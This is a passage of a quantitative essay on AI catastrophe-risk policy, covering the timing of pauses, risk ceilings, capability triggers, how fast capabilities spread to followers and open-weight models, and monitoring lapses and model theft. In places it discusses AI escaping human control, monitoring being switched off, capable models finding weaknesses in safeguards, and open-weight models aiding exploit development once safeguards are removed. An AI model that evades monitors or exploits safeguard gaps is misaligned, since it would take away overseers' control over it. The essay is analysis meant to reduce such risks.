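Early research loses some of this advantage if its results don't carry over to stronger models. Researchers may also learn more by studying a dangerous model than a weak one. Gan tests both possibilities for a 12-month pause in which companies move their capability researchers' computing power to safety. If knowledge keeps its value and research is equally productive throughout, the best time to pause is at the start, and the pause lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing at the start is still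 best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If instead half of the knowledge is lost by the end, waiting two months is better, but only negligibly.

There is a good reason to wait only when both changes apply. The best time to start the pause is then month 9, which lowers the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for starting at once. This 3-point difference is the most that waiting gains in any of the cases.

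In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom takes a more favourable view of late pauses. He asks when people now alive would want superintelligence to arrive, given that many of them would die of ageing or disease while they waited. Under many of his assumptions, the best policy is to move quickly until a very capable system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He and Gan disagree partly because they have different goals, as Gan's comparison of pauses counts only the risk of catastrophe. The rest of the disagreement depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker models, which nobody knows yet.

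### When slowing down adds danger

Pausing doesn't stop state hazard, the danger of having a model in use. Let A be the cumulative hazard still to come, w the monthly hazard of standing still at the current level of capability, and m the knowledge that a month of research adds. A short pause then lowers cumulative hazard by

v = mA - w

for each month that it lasts. The calculation assumes that the company afterwards follows the path it would have followed anyway.

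At the start of the high case, A is 1.386, w is 0.002 and m is 0.086, so a month's pause saves 0.117. Over time, the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to remove. By month 15.9, pausing for another month has no net benefit, and after that it makes a catastrophe more likely.

The turning point depends on how a company uses its computing power during the pause. If the computing power that had gone to capability research goes to safety, a pause helps until month 16.7. If all of it goes to customers, as in the AI Futures Project's simplest option, a pause helps only until month 14.8. In that case the company still learns from the models in use, but only half as fast as usual.

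If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development can raise the risk even early in the period. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power. This rule lengthens the period from 18 to 30 months and raises the risk by 5.4 points. Making researchers use older models, which slows development most near the end, raises the risk by 16.8 points.

By contrast, a complete 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points in Gan's model, even without any benefit from safety research. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the company later passes through the more dangerous levels faster, which reduces exposure by more than the wait adds. Gan's paper on racing shows the same effect when research slows. Halving the share of computing power devoted to research lengthens the period only from 18 to 22.1 months. A complete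 pause that starts in month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points, because the model that people keep using is already dangerous.

This benefit could easily become a harm. It assumes that a step to a stronger model is equally dangerous however quickly a company takes it. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, fast progress after a pause could cancel the gain. Bostrom lists a build-up of unused computing power during a pause among the ways a pause could backfire. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about the end of an international agreement.

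### A limit on monthly risk and a limit on delay

A government may want to promise both that the monthly risk will stay below some ceiling and that development will not fall so far behind that a foreign rival takes the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when it can keep both promises. In the example, each of three companies has a ceiling of about 1.6 percent a month, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

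Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Knowledge therefore has to halve the hazard 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling. Because of diminishing returns, putting all computing power into safety research multiplies the rate of learning by only 2.7, so each halving takes 2.9 months. All the halvings together take 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months available (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay).

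Gan derived this rate of learning from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a safety-case regime would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, treating the regime as a 12-month pause at the start with no growth in computing power. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as this implies, 30 months would be too short and no policy could keep both promises.

A policy that Gan calls *learn-then-replay* shows what would be enough:

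1. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and leaves capability where it is.
2. By then its computing power has grown fourfold, so it can follow the original development path, a year late, with 12.5 percent of that power instead of 50.
3. It puts the other 87.5 percent into safety research until it reaches the end of the path in month 30.

This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan's fitted value. The risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at that minimum and 2 percent at the fitted value. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan neither finds a policy that keeps both promises nor shows that none exists.

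Customers receive nothing for 30 months, and it is hard to imagine any company or government accepting that. Over five years, customers lose 13 percent of the value of the service, since most of that value comes after the period ends. If a government could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, the company could learn for 7.5 months and keep serving customers while it developed new models. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent over five years, and the risk would again be 8 percent.

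These results depend on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in terms of the hazard it removes. Amodei argues that current models make the research much more productive than it was a few years ago, but a government can't tell from this whether productivity is above or below Gan's threshold. The results also depend on whether knowledge lasts. If half of it is lost by the end of the period, learn-then-replay needs productivity 7 percent above the fitted value, so it fails in the central case.

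A ceiling can increase the risk if the research is weak. The company must then slow down for longer to stay below the ceiling, and a low hazard can add up over many extra months. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, one way of enforcing the ceiling requires 52 months of delay and raises the risk from 75 to 95 percent. A ceiling by itself also guarantees little, because three companies that all stayed at the limit for 30 months would create a combined risk of about 77 percent. A limit on cumulative hazard would control the overall risk more directly.

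Gan's calculation covers a single line of development in which everyone follows the rule. If only one of three equal companies used learn-then-replay, the other two would finish in month 18, when the adopter was 6 months into its replay. The hazard from those two companies alone would leave a risk of 60 percent.

### Adopting before the period starts

The table of late adoption supposes that companies know when the critical period begins. They don't, and adoption also takes an uncertain amount of time. Suppose both times are independent and exponentially distributed, so that each event is equally likely to happen in any month if it has not happened yet. If the average time is μ_a for adoption and μ_s for the start of the period, the chance that adoption comes first is

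P = μ_s / (μ_a + μ_s)

Suppose the times to adoption and to the start of the critical period are independent and exponentially distributed, with averages of 12 and 24 months. The probability that adoption comes first is then 2/3. Halving the average time to adoption raises this to 80 percent, while halving the average time to the start of the critical period instead lowers it to 50 percent.

A company that adopts late may still do so in time for the dangerous months. On these assumptions, companies that have not adopted when the period starts take another 12 months on average to adopt, and they miss the whole period about 22 percent of the time. Combined with Gan's profile, these assumptions give an average risk for all three companies together of about 33 percent if they are late and 12.9 percent if they are on time, or about 19 percent overall.

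The two times are probably not independent. A frightening advance in AI could bring the period closer and persuade companies to adopt, which would make late adoption less likely. But the same advance could make companies more eager to race. The exponential distribution also implies that the expected time remaining stays the same however long a company has been working, whereas a company that has spent a year installing monitoring should be closer to finishing than one that has just begun.

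Under this kind of uncertainty, Owen Cotton-Barratt favours working early and working on dangers that might arrive early, other things being equal (*Allocating risk mitigation across time*, 2015). More people will have time to work on later dangers, and additional work usually has diminishing returns. Applying this to AI, he argues that people may put too little effort into scenarios where it arrives soon, even if those scenarios are fairly unlikely. By the same reasoning, a practice that companies could adopt in three months may deserve more attention than a better one that would take three years.

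### How soon the period could start

Forecasts of when the critical period will start have changed quickly during 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder, the AI that starts the period, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

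A much larger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. With such a system, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. The Automated Coder would normally come earlier. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, in which case the whole critical period might be over by then.

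The main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4 percent.

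In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks a plan should work whether the decisive events come by the end of 2027 or later. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show far less AI ability than the usual benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing.

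OpenAI's own figures partly support both sides. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed by themselves rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. This is rapid progress, but people still do much of the work. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has released less, so he has little evidence about the company where METR found the acceleration.

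### Dates and capability triggers

When forecasts move this much, a rule that takes effect on a fixed date could easily miss the start of the period. The rule could instead take effect when AI reaches a certain capability, such as completing a set share of a company's research. If all three developers in the running example adopted the practice three months after the period started, the risk would be 14 percent, compared with 19 percent when the time of adoption is independent of the start of the period. If recognising the trigger and installing the practice took nine months, the risk would also be 19 percent.

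A trigger has to be based on something measurable. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. But an average can hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. A trigger set at 50 percent could therefore have been reached already or be some way off, depending on which tasks a regulator counted.

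Anthropic's experience shows that a company might be late to recognise that it has passed a trigger. Its safety policy includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks, based on METR's report, that Anthropic has already crossed it. Six weeks earlier, the company had estimated that research was going at least 1.5 times as fast as before. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough for people to disagree about whether almost any threshold within it has been crossed.

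In comments on a draft Californian report about frontier AI, LawAI, a legal research group, recommends thresholds that a government can measure and verify. It expects every threshold to become obsolete and wants governments to be able to update them quickly. For now it prefers thresholds based on the computing power used in training, combined with other measures. Computing power is easier to check than research speed, but a company could make its research much faster without a larger training run.

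It might be best for a practice to take effect when AI reaches a certain capability or on a certain date, whichever comes first. The practice would then still start if nobody noticed that AI had reached that capability. Starting cheap monitoring too early does little harm, but a pause that started too early could use up a lead that the country would need later, so a pause requires a more precise trigger.

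The AI Futures Project's risk cap does not depend on a single trigger, because assessors would keep revising their estimate of each company's risk. This would work well when the start of the critical period is uncertain, but only if the assessors noticed rising danger within weeks. If the hazard follows Gan's profile, assessments every three months could miss most of it.

### Whether the danger ends

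The model counts hazard only until the end of the critical period. If danger continues at a constant rate afterwards, a catastrophe will happen eventually, and a temporary practice can only delay it. Suppose the hazard after month 18 is 1 percent a month for all three developers together, and that they adopt the practice only during the critical period. In the high case, the probability of catastrophe is:

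| | Practice in force during the period | No practice |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the period | 12.9% | 75% |
| 10 years later | 73.8% | 92.5% |
| 30 years later | 97.6% | 99.3% |

The practice still helps in this case. It raises people's chance of surviving the period by 62 percentage points, and survivors then have about eight years on average before a catastrophe. Averaged over everyone, the gain is about five years, which might also give people time to find something better.

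The long-run result is different if the danger fades. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a month and then falls by 2 percent of its current level each month, it never adds more than 0.5 to the cumulative hazard. The eventual risk is then 47 percent with the practice and 85 percent without it. A temporary practice can therefore permanently reduce risk even when some danger remains, as long as the later hazard has a finite total.

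Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has been living through an unusually dangerous time since nuclear weapons arrived in 1945. People gained the power to destroy themselves faster than they learned to control it. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have only a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries. The danger must therefore fall if people are to have a long future, but this doesn't show that it will.

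The philosopher David Thorstad makes much of this gap in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose each century of survival is worth v, and the risk is r in every century. At the start of a century, the value of surviving it, including all the expected centuries after it, is v/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by fr. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

Removing all risk for one century adds only one century's worth of value, however high the risk is. A higher r means there is more risk to remove but also a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel. Thorstad concludes that reducing risk has enormous long-term value only if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there, and he thinks the usual arguments for such a fall are weak. His objection matters less to people who mainly want to protect those alive today, since they would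 value the extra years anyway.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2026) gives one reason to expect the hazard to fall. In the model, people spend more on safety as they become richer, because an extra purchase is worth less to them and they have more to lose. The hazard can first rise with new technology and then decline, and faster growth can lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous stage. If dangerous technology already exists, stopping all progress leaves people exposed to it indefinitely.

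The result depends partly on a planner who decides how much society spends on safety. Competing companies would spend less, so growing wealth might not be enough under partial adoption. Danger that comes from each new step also weakens the case for speed, especially if taking the steps faster makes them more dangerous.

The most direct hope for ending the danger from AI is still that very capable AI will help people align its successors. That hope is weaker if some developers never adopt good practices, because their systems may remain dangerous after the leading developer's systems have become safe.

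Gan also tests a case in which state hazard continues after the critical period and fades as people learn more. By Gan's formulas, about 83 percent of the total hazard falls after the period ends. Delay near the end of the period becomes much more valuable, because what researchers learn then also protects everyone afterwards. Making researchers use older models lowers the risk by 30 points in this case, compared with 7 in the baseline. If the danger lasts this long, a practice that companies abandon when the period ends would miss most of it.

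## How fast dangerous capability reaches non-adopters

When the leading developer adopts a safety practice, the practice covers all the danger from a new capability until someone else gains that capability. Coverage then falls, and how soon this happens depends on the *lag*, the time between the leader reaching a capability level and a follower reaching it.

Suppose a capability adds the same hazard each month at every developer that has it. One adopter reaches it first, and two non-adopters reach it L months later. Coverage over the first D months is then

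C = D / [D + 2(D - L)]

as long as D is at least L. Over 12 months, coverage is 43 percent with a lag of four months and 50 percent with a lag of six. It would be 33 percent with no lag, and it drifts back towards 33 percent over a longer time.

The lag matters much more if the danger ends when the leader finishes the critical period, because the followers then never go through the most dangerous months. The table below uses the high case of the running example and Gan's hazard profile, which puts nearly half the hazard in the final month. We assume that both followers take the same path as the leader but start later, and that adopting the practice doesn't slow the leader down.

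| Followers' lag | Coverage if only the leader adopts | Risk with no adopters | Risk if only the leader adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 75% | 62.1% |
| 1 month | 49% | 61.2% | 41.1% |
| 4 months | 73% | 46.9% | 19.5% |
| 6 months | 81% | 43.3% | 14.0% |
| 12 months | 94% | 38.7% | 7.2% |

If the followers instead remain dangerous until they finish too, the leader's adoption leaves a risk of 62.1 percent, however long the lag is. A lag protects people only if something during it makes the followers less dangerous.

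### Learning from the leader and copying its models

"Diffusion" can mean two processes. In one, a follower reaches a capability through its own research and by learning from the leader. It might read the leader's papers, hire the leader's staff or train on the output of the leader's models (*distillation*). This takes months, and the follower can then build the next model as well.

The other process is copying a finished model after its developer releases the weights (the numbers that make up the model) or somebody steals them. Copying takes only as long as a download, and any number of people can do it. Someone who only runs the copy adds state hazard but no step hazard, because they are not training a stronger model.

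Learning lowers coverage one developer at a time, but copying can lower it almost at once. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this problem for open-weight models. A developer can monitor users and ban those who misuse a model only while it controls access. Once the weights are public, people can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. Releasing weights also has benefits, including private use and some kinds of safety research.

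### How long a follower needs to catch up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country that follows a leader. In its simplest form, the follower's capability, F_B, grows according to

dF_B/dt = a + δ(F - F_B)

where F is the leader's capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the fraction of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month. In the full version, the follower's own research speeds up as its computing power and capability grow.

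If the leader halts, the gap shrinks by a + δG each month, where G is the gap at that moment. A follower that starts with a gap of G₀ therefore catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

months. Its lag before the halt, if it was keeping pace with the leader, was G₀/(a + δG₀). T is longer than this because the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer, and in the end only its own research moves it forward.

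With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, the formulas imply that learning provides about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. The follower closes about 16 percent of the original gap in the first month after the halt and less than 4 percent in the last. It closes 69 percent in the first six months and the remaining 31 percent in the next six. When Gan allows for growing computing power, the diffusion share is 81 percent and δ is 10.6 percent a month.

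The 81 percent share is inferred rather than observed. It follows from the AI Futures Project's suggestion that the follower is four to eight months behind and would need roughly 12 months to catch up. The simple formulas give 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag, so a small error in the lag changes the result considerably.

A follower that relies on its own research catches up much faster. Suppose it is six months behind when the leader halts and has learned nothing from the leader. If it has just enough computing power to keep pace, it catches up in six months, because it repeats the leader's last six months of progress at the same speed. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, because the leader had less when it made that progress.

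These figures imply a limit on how long a leader can safely hold back by itself. A leader that slows down without stopping keeps its lead only if its research moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability. Because research has diminishing returns, the leader can match that speed by devoting 0.86 percent of its computing power to capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But the common rule that looked best for three domestic companies cut this share to 0.06 percent, which would let the foreign follower overtake after about 13.6 months.

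A government can also lengthen the catch-up time by making it harder for the follower to learn from the leader or buy chips. Halving δ, perhaps through better security at the leading companies, raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If the leader pauses for all of that time to do safety research, the risk of a catastrophe in either country falls from 29 to 18 percent. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises the catch-up time to 13.5 months and lowers the risk to 24 percent. Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost, so we can't tell from these results which is the better investment.

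Stealing the leader's latest model would close the whole gap at once. With nothing left to copy, the thief would then advance only at the speed of its own research, so a leader that kept developing would pull ahead again. But the thief would still have the stolen model, which might already be dangerous.

### When a domestic rule raises global risk

A rule can make the leading country's developers safer and still make a catastrophe somewhere in the world more likely. Gan compares several rules for the leader's country, assuming the follower continues at full speed. The follower accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader would at full speed, so it is more dangerous at any given level of capability.

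| Rule in the leader's country | Global risk | Of which from the leader | Of which from the follower | Global risk if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Compute floors (5% capability research, 25% safety) | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Safety floor (25%, taken from customers) | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
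| 12-month pause with all computing power serving customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Research only with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

Without the follower, the monthly ceiling would lower the risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule on older models would lower it to 68. With the follower racing, both rules raise the risk overall. They slow the leader mainly near the end of the period, when models are most capable, and the follower nearly catches up in that time. It then spends months at the most dangerous levels of capability before the leader finishes.

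In terms of cumulative hazard, calculated from the rounded probabilities, the ceiling lowers the leader's hazard by about 0.34, from 1.39 to 1.05, and raises the follower's by more than 2, from about 0.2 to about 2.5. Leakage, in the sense used earlier for companies, is above 500 percent. The follower has not reacted to the rule, and its hazard rises only because it has had more time.

Compute floors avoid this by spreading the delay over the whole period, so less of it falls in the most dangerous months. A pause at the start also avoids it if the leader uses the time for safety research and resumes before the follower catches up. The safety floor doesn't slow the leader down, because it uses computing power that would otherwise serve customers. It lowers the risk less than a good pause, but it might suit a government that won't give up any of its lead.

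Even compute floors can slow the leader too much. If they cut the leader's capability research to 0.85 percent, just enough for it to stay ahead until the finish, global risk is 67 percent and nearly all of it comes from the follower.

The ranking depends heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere, for example by using its AI to defend against the other country's. Without this assumption, no rule in the table brings the risk below 86 percent, as the last column shows. Making the follower safer does help in this case. With somewhat looser compute floors, which allow 7.7 percent for capability research, Gan finds a risk of 90 percent. This falls to 51 percent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, and to 35 percent if it keeps its own slower programme but also absorbs half of the leader's safety progress. A country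 that expects to finish first but doubts it could protect everyone afterwards therefore has a strong reason to share its safety research.

### Measurements of the lag

Most measurements compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with the best *closed* models, whose developers control access. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

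By this method, open-weight models were about three months behind on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months behind from January to late May 2026. The method favors open-weight models, because a model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the resampled comparisons. If an open-weight model instead has to beat the best estimate of the older model's score, the average lag in 2026 rises to six months.

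AISI measured cyber capability separately because the ability to attack computer systems is one of the clearest dangers from a widely available model. It gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI regards the attack simulations as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them and they had no active defenders.

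The overall lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI found for most of 2025, but the gap may not have kept shrinking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. These measurements use different tests, so they don't establish a trend, but they suggest that four months is too short an estimate for some skills.

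These numbers make Gan's assumption of a follower country six months behind look reasonable, but they measure the time until anybody can have the capability through open weights. A rival company with closed models may be much closer to the leader. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had already outscored Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of exploit development, while open-weight models remained well behind. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to 12 months.

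### Why benchmarks may misstate the lag

Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise more aggressively for public benchmarks. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models unreleased. Epoch AI gives both as reasons why its estimate may be too short.

The size of the capability gap matters as well as the lag in months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60. When progress speeds up, the same lag means a larger difference in capability. On Gan's full-speed path, when the leader finished the critical period, a developer six months behind would have made less than a third of the period's total gain on the capability index.

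Dangerous abilities can also depend on a few difficult steps that an average score doesn't show. In July 2026, the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a model receives a known software vulnerability and has to develop a working exploit. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76 percent and Kimi K3 32 percent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

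Other considerations suggest that the usable lag is shorter than the tests imply:

- The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison. An attacker would normally face those safeguards, but Kimi K3 helped with exploits without resistance.
- AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models.
- Open-weight models are often cheaper to run, so an attacker can afford more attempts. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten tries.

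The lag can also differ greatly between similar tasks. A co-founder of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's coding agent at detecting one common type of flaw, but no open-weight model came close to Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits. By the end of October, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw. An attacker may therefore need much less than the leader's full capability to do serious damage.

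None of these tests measures the chance that an AI escapes human control. A follower's model might be less able to escape than the leader's but more likely to do so, if its developer watches it less closely. The lag between developers with weak security and those with strong security may matter more for that danger than any benchmark.

### When many people hold a dangerous capability

A model of three developers leaves out the people who obtain a capability after its release or theft. Each may be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but there could be a great many of them. Sotos (2019) studied this problem in *Biotechnology and the Lifetime of Technical Civilizations*. If N people can each destroy a civilisation, and each has a chance p of doing so in a given year, the hazard is Np per year. The average time until disaster is then 1/(Np) years, or one year if there are a million such people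 and each has a one-in-a-million chance.

As a dangerous capability spreads, the growing number of holders can soon affect total risk more than what the first developers do. Suppose each holder has a 0.01 percent chance per month of causing a catastrophe. If three developers hold the capability and nobody else ever gains it, the risk over five years is 1.8 percent. If the number of holders instead doubles every six months, it reaches about 3,000 after five years, and the risk over that period is 93 percent.

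In that case, a practice that removed 90 percent of the original three developers' hazard would lower the risk by only about 0.1 percentage points. Keeping the capability among the three for one more year before the doubling starts would lower the risk to 49 percent by the same date. Much of that reduction would only be a delay, though, unless people used the year to reduce the danger. For this kind of danger, a company's security and its decisions about releasing weights may matter far more than how carefully the company uses the model.

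Bostrom (2019) takes the idea further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one of his examples, anyone could make a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Restraint by most people would not be enough, because a few would want to use one. Bostrom argues that only much stronger policing and global governance could make such a world safe, but acknowledges that those powers would carry serious dangers.

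The simple model probably exaggerates the danger from late holders. It assumes they are as able to cause harm as early holders, but many would lack the money, skill or equipment. It also holds p, each holder's chance of causing harm, constant, though defences might improve as the capability spreads. If p halved every 12 months while the number of holders doubled every six, the five-year risk would be about 15 percent instead of 93 percent. If p halved every six months, the two effects would cancel and the five-year risk would stay at 1.8 percent.

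*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a reason to think that defences could keep up with the spread of dangerous capabilities. As training becomes cheaper, more developers can reach any given capability, but the same improvements let the largest developers build stronger models. Capabilities such as hacking and social manipulation are therefore likely to appear first in the models of the few companies that spend the most on computing power. Those companies have a chance to find the danger and warn others before it spreads, and by then they may have better models to use for defence. Pilz and colleagues add that companies' incentives may not lead them to deal with the most severe risks, so their decisions need outside scrutiny.

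### Using the lag to prepare

Toner (2025) argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* that governments should use this lag, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*, to prepare, because trying to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities altogether would probably fail. AISI similarly describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without safeguards.

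Only part of the lag is available for building and installing defences. Suppose open-weight models reach a new hacking capability six months after the leader. If the leader needs two months to recognise the danger, engineers need two more to build a defence, and users take three to install it, the defence arrives a month late. Earlier testing would help as much as a longer lag, and so would faster updates, particularly since the Firefox result shows that publishing a fix can help attackers before it protects anyone.

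A leader that keeps a dangerous model to itself also wastes some of its lead time, because the people who maintain important software cannot use the model to find security weaknesses in their code. Giving them early access could fix this, but every extra user makes theft or misuse a little more likely. For biological threats, a lead of a few months may be too short even if everyone cooperates, because vaccines and protective equipment take time to manufacture and distribute. That work would have to start before the leading developer reaches the dangerous capability.

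## When a brief lapse decides the outcome

A leader's lag protects people only while the leader keeps its models secure and its safeguards working. A *lapse* is a limited period when an adopter's practice is not in force, perhaps because somebody switched off a monitor or a new testing system never had one. The extra danger from a *reversible* lapse ends when the practice resumes. An *irreversible* lapse has effects the company cannot undo, such as a stolen copy of a model.

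### Lapses that end when the practice returns

Suppose all three developers in the running example follow the practice, so the risk is 12.9 percent in the high case. As before, three quarters of the unprotected hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. For simplicity, suppose also that the monthly hazard is constant within the first 15 months and within the last 3.

With 90 percent efficacy, a developer's hazard becomes ten times as high while its practice is off. A lapse therefore adds 90 percent of the unprotected hazard that falls on the affected developers in that time:

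| Lapse | Risk in the high case | Risk in the low case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 2.8% |
| All three developers, one month in the first 15 | 14.7% | 3.3% |
| One developer, one month in the last 3 | 21.5% | 4.9% |
| All three developers, one month in the last 3 | 36.3% | 8.9% |

One late month without the practice does as much harm as a lapse lasting all of the first 15 months. With Gan's original profile, in which the hazard rises steeply until the end, a lapse by all three developers in the final month would leave a risk of about 52 percent. But in the simplified version, a one-day lapse in the last 3 months would add less than 1 percentage point. Estimating the harm from a lapse therefore requires knowing how dangerous the period was as well as how long the lapse lasted.

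If a one-month lapse by all three developers were equally likely to fall in any month, the average risk would be 18.3 percent. That figure is probably too low, because lapses may be more common late in the period, when companies would be changing their systems quickly and more capable models would be better at finding weaknesses in the safeguards.

A company can choose when some lapses happen. If it has to replace its monitoring system, which might leave a gap of a few days, it should do this early in the period.

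### Leaks and thefts

A leak gives non-adopters a capability earlier than they would otherwise have had it. Let L be the lag with which they would have reached the capability without the leak, R the number of months left in the critical period, and g the hazard they add each month once they have it. The leak then adds

g × min(L, R)

to the cumulative hazard. The minimum appears because access after the period ends doesn't count in this model.

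Suppose g is 0.03, slightly more than the monthly average for one unprotected developer in the high case. The three original developers keep their practice in force and contribute 0.139 over the period. The total risk is then:

| Months left | 12-month lag, no leak | 12-month lag, leak | 4-month lag, no leak | 4-month lag, leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20.4% | 44.5% | 37.4% | 44.5% |
| 9 | 12.9% | 33.5% | 25.1% | 33.5% |
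| 3 | 12.9% | 20.4% | 12.9% | 20.4% |

In the low case, with g reduced in proportion, a leak with 15 months left raises the risk to 11.5 percent, from 4.6 percent if the lag is 12 months and from 9.3 percent if it is four months.

If followers catch up through their own research, a leak matters most when AI capabilities spread slowly. With 15 months left in the high case, a leak adds 24 points to the risk when the lag is 12 months and 7 points when it is four. With a lag of six months, close to recent measurements for open-weight models, it adds 11 points. If followers were only days behind, a leak would hardly change the outcome, because they would soon have the capability anyway and the risk would already be close to 44.5 percent without the leak.

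Fast copying after a leak makes the leak hard to undo. Suppose a thief has one copy of a model, the number of copies doubles every two days, and investigators have a 95 percent chance of finding and deleting each one. After four days there are four copies, and investigators have an 81 percent chance of deleting them all. After two weeks there are 128, and the chance is about 0.1 percent. These numbers are invented, but the chance of deleting every copy would fall quickly for any plausible rate of copying.

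The claim that rapid diffusion makes lapses decisive is therefore right only if "diffusion" means copying. A leak is most likely to decide the outcome when the recipients could not soon have built the model themselves and can spread it faster than anyone can remove it. Enough of the critical period must also remain for them to use the model, and it must be dangerous in their hands.

The last condition may fail for an early leak. A model stolen in month 3 is much weaker than the models of month 17, and by month 17 defenders may have fixed the weaknesses it can exploit. The leak would still matter if the thief used the model to speed up its own research. A theft near the end leaves less time for misuse but involves a more dangerous model. For a theft with 3 months left to add as much hazard as one with 15 months left and a 12-month lag, g would have to be 0.12 instead of 0.03.

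A leak from one developer can also do nearly as much harm as leaks from all three, because a thief needs only one sufficiently capable model. If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 14 percent. Protection against theft therefore roughly follows the weakest-link rule, even if monitoring follows the additive rule.

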